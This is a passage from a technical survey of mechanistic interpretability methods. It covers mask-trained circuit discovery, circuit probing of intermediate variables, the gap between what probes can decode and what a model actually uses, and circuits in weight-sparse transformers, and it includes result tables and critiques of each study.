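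After training, the mask still contains some intermediate values. Bhaskar and colleagues use the average of all the values as the fraction of edges to keep, then find the threshold that keeps that fraction. If five edges end with values of 0.99, 0.96, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, the average is 0.6, so the top three survive. Rounding raises the third edge from 65% of its clean signal to 100% and cuts the fourth from 35% to zero. The rounded circuit therefore differs slightly from the one that gradient descent optimised, and its score has to be measured in a new run.

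### What to mask and what to optimise

Methods differ in the units they mask, in what replaces a missing unit, and in the task loss. The earliest of the three main designs is subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). They wanted an alternative to the usual probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Such a classifier may learn the task itself, so its success is weak evidence about the model. They instead looked for a subset of the weights in BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, that could do the task with all the other weights set to zero. The mask can cover single weights, but in most experiments all the weights of one neuron shared a mask value.

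Dependency parsing means working out which word in a sentence each word depends on. On this task, the masked network scored 86.9%, a probe with one hidden layer scored 76.7%, and BERT with all its weights trained scored 89.9%. But Cao and colleagues trained the mask together with a new output layer on labelled sentences, so the experiment tests whether BERT contains something useful for parsing and doesn't explain any score that BERT itself produces.

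Edge Pruning learns a mask to preserve the model's own output, using a loss that compares the masked model with the full one. It masks connections instead of weights and replaces the value of each removed connection with the value from the corrupted prompt. This uses a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of the shared residual stream. The program therefore has to store every earlier output separately and add them up again for each component.

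DiscoGP masks both weights and edges and replaces whatever it removes with zero. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced it, and a later version appeared as *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), where "sheaf" is the name for a circuit that works in isolation. The method draws a random s for each unit much as the hard concrete distribution does, rounds it to 0 or 1, and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradient. Its loss has three terms:

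L = L_faith + λ_c·L_complete + λ_s·L_sparse.

L_faith is −log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's top answer and p(ŷ) is the probability that the circuit gives it. L_sparse is the expected fraction of weights and edges in the circuit. L_complete is computed on the complement, which the program gets by swapping the zeros and ones in the mask. It is smallest when the complement gives equal probability to all possible answers, so training pushes everything useful for the task into the circuit.

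| Method | Units masked | Replacement | Task loss | Largest model in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Weights, singly or in groups | Zero | Error on the correct labels | BERT, 110 million parameters |
| Edge Pruning | Edges | Value from the corrupted prompt | KL divergence from the full model | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters |
| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Zero | Error on the full model's top answer, plus a term for the complement | GPT-2 Small, 117 million parameters |

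Yu and colleagues compared several methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, where guessing between the two names gives 50%:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

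Subnetwork probing removed 98% of the weights, but the remaining weights were spread across 94% of the components, so the wiring was no simpler. Masking edges as well reduced the share of components with remaining weights to 17%.

ACDC's poor score of 51.6% reflects a difference in ablation. ACDC chose its edges by replacing the values on removed edges with corrupted ones, while Yu and colleagues tested the resulting circuit by replacing them with zeros. They defend this stricter test by pointing out that corrupted values are almost the same as clean ones. On this task, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.996, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because two nearly parallel vectors can still differ in the part that encodes the name. Resampling is meant to preserve what both prompts share, so high similarity is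 expected. The score shows that ACDC's circuit can't run on its own, but not that it has the wrong edges for telling the names apart.

A complement that fails under zero ablation isn't good evidence that the circuit is right. ACDC's complement was at chance too, even though ACDC's circuit failed.

### From GPT-2 Small to 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on held-out prompts, whereas earlier researchers had usually tested a circuit on the prompts they used to find it. On a version of the Mary-and-John task with many sentence templates, all three methods removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges, but their circuits differed widely in KL divergence from the full model:

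| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the number of training steps stays the same and each step uses new examples. Its advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as the same task with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't compare it with EAP-IG, which would have been a stronger baseline than EAP.

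They then moved to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, with 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one mask with a written instruction in the prompt and another with three solved examples instead. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

| | Edges | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy | Same answer as full model |
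|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04% of the model's edges. The 653 edges they share reach 72.5% accuracy on their own with the instruction and 68.25% with the solved examples. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies on much the same mechanism in both settings, although the drop in accuracy shows that the shared part is incomplete.

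This is strong evidence that mask training works on a model of this size, at least for a narrow task with two possible answers. But Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of the circuit. In that part, one head attends from "and" or "or" to what comes before it, and a later head attends from the next term back to the operator. They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression, but they didn't test this.

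Another limitation is that every new behaviour needs a mask trained from scratch. *MechRL* (2026) proposes training a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges, so that experience with one behaviour could help with the next. Other recent work changes the mask itself. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* trains masks for whole blocks and single neurons together, with a separate penalty at each level. *S^3martCirc* (2026) gives each component three coefficients that sum to one, for being unimportant, only passing information on, and doing part of the computation.

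### The right answer or the model's answer

Training a mask on correct answers can make the masked model better at the task than the original model it is supposed to explain. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". They tested it on sentences where such a phrase describes the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", and it translated 47.0% correctly. After they trained a mask on the correct translations of other sentences of this new type, the masked model got 91.4% right. When the phrase described the subject, the mask raised accuracy from 0% to 57%, though this varied widely between runs.

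Kumon and Yanaka infer that part of the trained model already contained a solution. They may be right, but the circuit can't explain why the full model fails on more than half of the sentences. An explanation of the output score has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so the loss should compare the circuit's output with the model's output rather than with the correct answers.

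Edge Pruning trains the mask to match the full model's whole output distribution. Mondorf and colleagues do the same, using continuous sparsification to find the neurons behind ten string operations, such as reversing a sequence, in a 58-million-parameter model. For the six operations that take a single string, the circuits scored above 0.94 on a measure of agreement with the full model where 1 is a perfect match. Yu and colleagues object that matching the whole distribution penalises a circuit for changes that have nothing to do with the task. Their method, DiscoGP, therefore matches only the model's top answer, ŷ, which preserves the model's mistakes but not its confidence. The loss, −log p(ŷ), keeps falling until the circuit gives that answer a probability of 1, whatever probability the full model gives it. If the aim is to explain a logit difference or a reward, the most direct loss is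 the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model give the same answers either. With the written instruction, the CodeLlama circuit's accuracy was less than three percentage points below the full model's, but their answers differed 10% of the time. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit was wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of the expressions, and the reverse happened on about 3.6%.

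Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. One of them, Wav2Vec 2.0, identified 55.3% of vowels correctly when they kept it frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. A circuit that reproduced the frozen model's answers would have scored about the same, but the circuit they found, with 3.1% of the model's weights and 0.6% of its edges, identified 85.6%. That was more than the 77.8% they got by retraining the top two layers. Wei and colleagues treat such circuits as computations that the model learned in its original training, though they acknowledge that the mask's trainable parameters add some capacity to adapt. Their control suggests that this capacity is large. When they replaced the classifier with a fixed random one, so that they trained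 only the mask, accuracy was still 85.3%, and even a mask over a randomly initialised network reached 74.3%.

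## Circuit probing for intermediate variables

A mask trained to preserve the score shows which parts of a model the score depends on, but not what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues had to work out the role of each head in the Mary-and-John circuit by hand. In circuit probing, the researcher instead starts by guessing an intermediate variable, a quantity that the model might compute on the way to its answer, and then looks for the neurons that compute it. For instance, a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may first compute whether the subject, "keys", is plural. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced the method in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* and tried it on three kinds of arithmetic task and on two sizes of GPT-2.

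### Training a mask on a variable

Circuit probing examines one attention or MLP block at a time, at one token position, usually the last. If some of the block's neurons compute whether the subject is singular or plural, the output of those neurons alone should point in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones, whatever else differs between the sentences. The block's other neurons obscure this pattern, and the mask is meant to remove them. "Neuron" here means a column in any of the block's weight matrices, so attention blocks have neurons too. The resulting circuit is part of a single block, not a path from input to output.

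The model stays frozen, and continuous sparsification turns the trainable mask into zeros and ones. The objective is

minimise −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} exp(−d(v_i, v_j)) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d(v_i, v_k)) ] + λ Σ_n m_n.

Here b is the number of examples in a batch, v_i is the masked block's output on example i, y_i is the value of the hypothesised variable, and m_n is the mask value of neuron n. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones.

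The first term is the soft nearest neighbour loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain a version that uses squared distance and an adjustable temperature. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a second example, drawn at random with closer ones more likely, would have the same label. Suppose two sentences have singular subjects and two have plural ones. If all four outputs are equally far apart, the probability is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the singular outputs point one way and the plural outputs the opposite way, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 2e^(−2)) = 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

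The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, so if no group of neurons sorts the examples by the variable, the mask with the lowest loss is empty.

Lepori and colleagues then test the circuit in two ways:

1. They pick one of the circuit's output vectors at random for each value of the variable, and classify new examples by whichever of these vectors is nearest. High accuracy means that the circuit's output sorts inputs by the variable.
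2. They invert the mask, which sets the circuit's neurons to zero and leaves the rest of the model intact, and measure how often the model still gives the right answer.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with one reference vector per value has almost no capacity to learn the variable itself, unlike an ordinary probe. The mask has some capacity to learn it, as Wei and colleagues found when they trained masks over random networks.

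The second test connects the variable to the output score. The training loss contains the variable's value but not the model's answer, so training doesn't favour neurons that affect the answer. If ablating the selected neurons still ruins the answer, that is new evidence. Training a mask on the score instead selects neurons for their effect on the answer, but gives no information about what they compute. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, training a mask to select components that, when patched, change the model's output in ways the researcher specified in advance. This builds the causal test into training, but the researcher has to know what each intervention should do to the output.

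### Arithmetic models with known solutions

The first task was to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). A model could square both numbers and subtract, or it could use the identity a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on 60% of all pairs of integers from 0 to 112, and it answered all the remaining pairs correctly. They then looked in the attention block for each of the four possible intermediate variables.

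The circuit probing paper compares its method with several older ones. The simplest is training linear and nonlinear probes on the residual stream. Amnesic probing erases all the information about a variable that a linear probe could read, then measures how much worse the model's answers become. Causal abstraction analysis tests a full hypothesis about the model's algorithm by swapping values between prompts. If the model computes a² and then subtracts b², replacing the part of the activation that holds a² with its value from another prompt should produce the answer for the new a and the original b. Boundless distributed alignment search learns which part of the activation to swap.

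| Variable | Circuit probing accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Swaps that gave the predicted answer | Model accuracy after ablating the circuit | Model accuracy after amnesic erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 98% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100% | 35.3% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100% | 35.2% |

The model squares the numbers first. Circuit probing returned an empty circuit for both a + b and a − b, so ablating it changed nothing. Further training supports the same conclusion, because the trained model learned to compute a² faster than a new model did but learned to compute a + b more slowly.

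Amnesic probing gave the least clear result. Erasing a + b cut the model's accuracy to 35%, even though a linear probe couldn't decode a + b. Part of the reason may be that a variable with 113 values can occupy up to 112 directions, and this model's residual stream has only 128. Erasing the variable may therefore also remove much of the other information in the stream.

The ablation result is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. The circuits for a² and −b² each contain about 53% of the attention block's parameters, and the results for this task don't show what happens when a random half of the block is ablated. Removing any half of the only attention block might have ruined the answers.

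In the second experiment, one model learned two tasks. Each prompt contained a task label and three numbers, a, b and c. The answer to task 1 depended on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and the answer to task 2 on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. The tasks share the variable a modulo 29, and each has one other variable, which Lepori and colleagues call its free variable. If the model reuses one computation of the shared variable, ablating that computation should ruin performance on both tasks, whereas ablating the computation of a free variable should ruin performance only on the task that uses it.

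| Method | Variable removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | Shared, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Circuit probing | Shared, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Circuit probing | Free variable of task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Circuit probing | Free variable of task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |
| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on task 1 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on task 2 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
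| Amnesic probing | Free variable of task 1 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Amnesic probing | Free variable of task 2 | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Unlike amnesic probing, circuit probing recovers the expected pattern. But the separation is only partial, because removing either free variable also badly harmed the other task. The choice of where to ablate also favoured separation. The two free-variable circuits overlapped almost completely in the attention block's output matrix but were mostly distinct in the matrix that computes queries, keys and values. After seeing this difference, Lepori and colleagues ablated neurons only in the second matrix.

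This experiment also exposed a problem with nonlinear probes. Unlike linear probes and circuit probing, they could decode a variable based on the number that the current task ignores. To test whether the model uses what the nonlinear probes decode, Lepori and colleagues adjusted the activations until a probe output a different value, then let the model continue from there. They could always change the probe's output this way. The model's answer almost always changed too, but it almost never became the right answer for the new value, because the altered activations had broken the computation.

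### Grokking, and a variable the model doesn't need

In the third experiment, a model learned to compute a² + b modulo 113 from a third of all pairs. It showed grokking, fitting its training examples long before it could answer new ones. Accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed quickly to near perfect by epoch 17,500. Circuit probing tracked the formation of a² inside the attention block. The probing accuracy increased gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the model had developed most of the circuit for a² before its accuracy on new pairs climbed quickly. Linear and nonlinear probes reached 100% almost at the start of training, which would suggest that the model represented a² all along.

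The more important test used b², which plays no part in the task. Linear and nonlinear probes recovered it from the trained model with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9%. Chance for circuit probing is about 50% here because almost every square modulo 113 comes from two integers. For example, 2 and 111 both square to 4. If the neurons encode only which integer b is, the single reference vector for the value 4 comes from either 2 or 111 and classifies only that one correctly.

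A linear probe can decode b², or any other function of b, if the vectors for the different integers are linearly independent, even if the model never computes that function. The vectors can be independent because there are 113 integers and 128 dimensions. A mask can only delete neurons, so the remaining neurons must themselves produce similar vectors for 2 and 111, which have the same square modulo 113. The loss function alone doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. When Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe with the same loss and nearest-neighbour test, its accuracy was low throughout, and in this experiment it didn't distinguish a² from b².

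Causal abstraction gave the same result as circuit probing: the influence of a² on the output grew during training, and b² never had any influence. Amnesic probing gave the wrong result for both variables. Erasing a² brought accuracy on new pairs close to zero at every stage of training, and erasing b² also lowered accuracy, though less by the end. Because each input integer determines its square, erasing the squares also erases the input.

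The experiment also supports the worry about ablating half a block. Removing the neurons that circuit probing returned for b² destroyed the model's performance, even though the first test had shown that these neurons don't compute b². An ablation is therefore evidence about a variable only if the nearest-neighbour test has succeeded, and even then a large effect could have another cause.

Erasure also performs poorly in language models. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of changing how BERT represents the number of a sentence's subject. Independent probes measured, on scales from 0 to 1, completeness, which is how fully the intervention changed the subject's number, and selectivity, which is how well it preserved the number of another noun near the verb. In the last layer, the two erasure methods scored 0.33 and 0.30 for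 completeness, and both scored 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which changes singular to plural or the reverse, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. It also made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no real input corresponds to it. Replacing "boy" with "boys" makes the noun plural, but no English noun could replace it and have no number at all. They acknowledge that this mismatch may also have made their checks unreliable, because the probes they used for checking were trained only on natural activations. LEACE, the newer erasure method that Lepori and colleagues used, was not among the six methods tested.

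### Agreement and reflexives in GPT-2

The fourth experiment used ordinary language models, for which nobody can write down the full algorithm in advance. Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about that full algorithm, whereas circuit probing requires a hypothesis about only one variable. Lepori and colleagues chose two rules of English that depend on whether a noun is singular or plural. A verb must agree with its subject, and a reflexive pronoun such as "themselves" must agree with the noun it refers to.

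They trained each mask on 2,000 sentence openings that contained one distracting noun, such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires". The labels marked the subject, or the noun that the pronoun refers to, as singular or plural. The output score was the difference in logits between "is" and "are" for agreement, and between "himself" or "herself" and "themselves" for reflexives. They tested each ablation on new openings of the same type and on longer ones with two distracting nouns.

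In GPT-2 Small, the largest effect for both rules came from the attention block of layer 6. Ablating the circuit there made the model much worse at choosing the right form, including in the longer sentences. Lepori and colleagues also ablated five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit. None of these ablations harmed performance. This control, which the arithmetic experiments lacked, rules out the explanation that the damage came merely from the number of neurons removed from the block.

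Ablation also seems to have left the model's other predictions mostly intact. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the ablated model's 15 most likely next tokens still included much the same punctuation and function words. But "are" and "have" dropped off the list, "is" appeared on it, and "was" moved above "were". These lists cover just a couple of sentences, so they only illustrate the effect.

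The circuits for agreement and reflexives lie in the same block but share few neurons, which is surprising because both concern the number of an earlier noun. The model may compute the two separately, or the block may contain several sets of neurons that sort sentences by number, and the probe's training may have found a different set for each. Lepori and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities.

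Lepori and colleagues also looked for an earlier step, where the model first computes whether a word is singular or plural, by training a mask on the distracting noun at that noun's position. In GPT-2 Small, this step happens in the first MLP block. Ablating the circuit there reduced agreement with the subject almost to chance, though the mask had been trained on a different noun. The same neurons apparently compute the number of any noun, and the attention block in layer 6 then makes the number of the relevant noun available where the model predicts the verb or pronoun. Linear probes could decode number with near-perfect accuracy from the early layers onwards, so they did not show where these steps occur.

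The results in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters, were mixed. Circuit probing found a circuit for reflexives in the attention block of layer 7, and ablating it had the expected effect. It found no circuit for agreement, where ablation caused only small drops in performance, in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, but they didn't test this by ablating several circuits together.

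### Variables a model represents but doesn't use

The result for b² is an example of a general problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode from a network's activations and information that the network's later computations use. Networks can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how important the decoded information is.

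It would be easy to dismiss b² as a variable that nobody would have proposed for that task. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a case where the candidate variables came straight from the formula for the answer. They trained 10-layer transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D, counting from zero on the right. The formula is

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

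where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In base 8, the number 500 is written 764, so the digit at position 1 is 6. The formula gets there in four steps: 8^1 = 8, 500/8 = 62.5, rounding down gives 62, and 62 modulo 8 is 6. On combinations of N and B that were not in the training data, three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy.

In tests with linear probes, the models appeared to follow these steps. At the token that gives D, a probe could read B^D after the first layer with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00. It could read the quotient N/B^D two layers later with an R² of 0.96. The answer appeared late, at the positions where the model writes its output, with an R² of 0.94. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the activations contained much more than a simple correlation with the inputs.

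A control on untrained networks with random weights should already have raised doubts. Probes could still read the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Random attention brings some information about N and B to the D token, and random MLP blocks mix it in nonlinear ways that a linear probe can use.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the D token. They chose pairs of prompts, a source and a donor, that differed in only one of the three inputs. They ran the model on the source prompt, but whenever an output position attended to the D token, at any layer, they replaced that token's keys and values with those from the donor run. If this connection carried the quotient, a donor with a different N or B should change the answer. With a different N or B, the model gave the source's answer 100% of the time. With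 a different D, it gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take the value of D from this token, and nothing that depends on N or B.

This evidence is unusually strong because D comes immediately before the output in the test prompts, so only the output positions can attend to it. The patching therefore covers every way a quotient stored at D could affect the answer.

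Two further experiments support this. Blocking attention from the output positions to the D token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%, so the output positions get information from D in the early layers. A greedy search similar to ACDC found circuits that reached 93.40% accuracy with about 20% of the candidate attention connections. In these circuits, N, B and D travel to the output positions along mostly separate routes and meet only there. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three models' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

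The study's title is broader than its result. Darade and Thorat show that the quotient the probes found at the D token isn't a step towards the answer. They didn't analyse the output positions, and they say the model could still combine the three numbers there by something like the formula. They suggest that the quotient at the D token could be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so neurons that do useful arithmetic at the output may produce similar quantities elsewhere that the model doesn't use.

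Studies of larger language models give similar but less clear results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Ablating 16 to 54 features that ranked high on both measures changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6%, and ablating random ones changed it for 1%.

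Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so a large effect was expected. The small effect of the other features is more informative. The gap was narrower on a held-out half of the data, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper split in Gemma-2-2B between the features that contribute to a toxicity probe and those that contribute to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and hardly affected the probe. The two sets were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the token in 25% of cases. The experiment covers only one token, and the model might use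 its representation of toxicity later in its answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of model, which solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables, but ablating the directions they used had effects that were weak or about as large as those of random controls.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes in an image. In the last layers, probes read the total with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image that contained shapes, but patching those parts no longer changed the model's count. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from the same parts, but patching one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A search that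 starts with whatever a probe reads best would have missed the layers where these parts affect the count.

### What circuit probing leaves open

Circuit probing avoids the error that linear probing produced for b², but it can only test variables that someone has thought of. There were two obvious algorithms for computing a² − b², but nobody has a short list of candidate variables for most of what a language model does. The base-digit study shows that even researchers with an exact formula can choose the wrong candidates.

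A failed search doesn't show that the variable is absent. Lepori and colleagues say the method can't provide evidence that a real-world model definitely does not perform a computation. For example, GPT-2 Medium obviously has some way of making verbs agree with their subjects, but circuit probing didn't find it. A model may spread the computation over several blocks, while each mask covers only one. It may also represent the variable in a form that deleting neurons can't isolate, for instance if every relevant neuron also responds to something else.

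The method also can't replace one value of a variable with another. A block may contain several circuits, and Lepori and colleagues don't know how their outputs combine into the single vector that the block adds to the residual stream. They can remove the circuit for the subject's number, but they can't make it output "plural" for a singular subject and check whether the model then writes "are". Causal abstraction, AlterRep and the donor experiment on base digits all test predictions of that kind, which are much less likely to come true by accident than a drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. Ablation can show that the output depends on a component without showing what the component does.

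Finally, the ablation removes neurons from the model's weights, which affects every token position, although the mask is trained at only one. This was useful for nouns in GPT-2 Small, where neurons found at one noun turned out to serve another. But it could produce a false result in a model like the one for base digits. Circuit probing might find neurons that sort inputs by the quotient at the D token, and ablating them might ruin the answer because the same neurons do something else at the output. Both tests would then succeed even though the model never uses the quotient at the D token.

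## Transformers trained to have sparse weights

A search can find a small circuit only if the model contains one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues therefore trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, so that small circuits would form during training. They then used a learned mask to look for these circuits.

Training transformers to have sparse weights is a response to superposition. A dense model can spread a feature over many neurons without extra connections, because every neuron already has a weight to every channel of the residual stream. If each neuron has only a few nonzero weights, spreading a feature uses up connections that the model needs for other things.

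### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

The models have the GPT-2 architecture with small changes, usually with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they learn from Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Compute gradients for all the weights, including those at zero, and update them with a standard optimiser.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

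A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if its next update makes it one of the largest. The fraction of weights kept starts at 100% and falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The main exception is a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which. The model adds the table's entries to the logits so that the sparse weights don't have to store this information.

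Gao and colleagues also made the activations sparse, though much less so than the weights. They kept only the largest quarter of the values among the neurons, among the attention channels, and wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and set the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

### Pruning to a target loss

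To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a Python snippet, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes using a version of the straight-through estimator. They minimized the error on the correct answers plus a penalty for each node kept. A removed node takes its average value over the training text, and the same mask applies to every prompt and token position.

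They then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit's task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its remaining nodes.

They chose mean ablation because resampling from a paired prompt gave smaller but incomplete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit found with resampling would leave out the components that copy the name.

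Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly harmed performance on the task.

This is good evidence that sparse training makes small sufficient circuits easier to find, but the procedure has two weaknesses as a way of explaining the model. It trains the mask on the correct answers instead of the model's own answers. It also rescales and shifts each circuit's logits after pruning, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found pruned circuits that work differently from the full model.

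Removing weights from a trained model doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained vision transformer made its circuits slightly larger. The circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units in the dense model, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is loose, because the pruned models were much less sparse and had already lost almost all their accuracy at 90% sparsity.

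### A circuit that counts brackets

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python list. After "[1, 2, 3" the right token is "]", and after "[[1, 2], [3, 4" it is "]]". The published circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, and works in three steps:

1. **Detecting.** The embedding of "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket.
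2. **Averaging.** This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about equally to all earlier tokens. It therefore averages the bracket signal over the context and writes the result to another residual channel. Gao and colleagues interpret the size of this number as the nesting depth.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token matches the query strongly. In a flat list the sink wins and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list the query is large enough to beat the sink, and the head raises the logit of "]]".

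The second step measures something closer to the density of opening brackets than their depth. One opening bracket among 10 tokens and two among 20 give the same average, 0.1. If the model works this way, it should make two kinds of mistakes, and Gao and colleagues found both. After a code comment with unmatched opening brackets, the model closed a flat list with "]]". When they made a nested list very long, the unpruned model closed it with "]", and the error tracked the activation of the depth channel. These results are more convincing than a low task loss because the researchers used the circuit to predict failures on inputs unlike those used to find it. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists, so they may use a similar average.

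The count of 7 nodes and 4 edges depends on some manual simplification. In the full model, layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, apparently amplifying the signal from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. To check that this was harmless, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss on general Python text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. The linear function recovers about 80% of what layer 3 contributes, and the rest is unexplained. They simplified a later MLP block in a similar way.

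The circuit also isn't isolated from the rest of the model. Its channels have 283 edges, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without prompts designed for the task. They are more optimistic about the circuit for closing strings, whose main components have only 41 edges, 9 of which belong to the circuit. They chose the circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

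### Interpreting single weights

A hand-picked circuit may not be representative of the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python rule describing those tokens. For one weight in the Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

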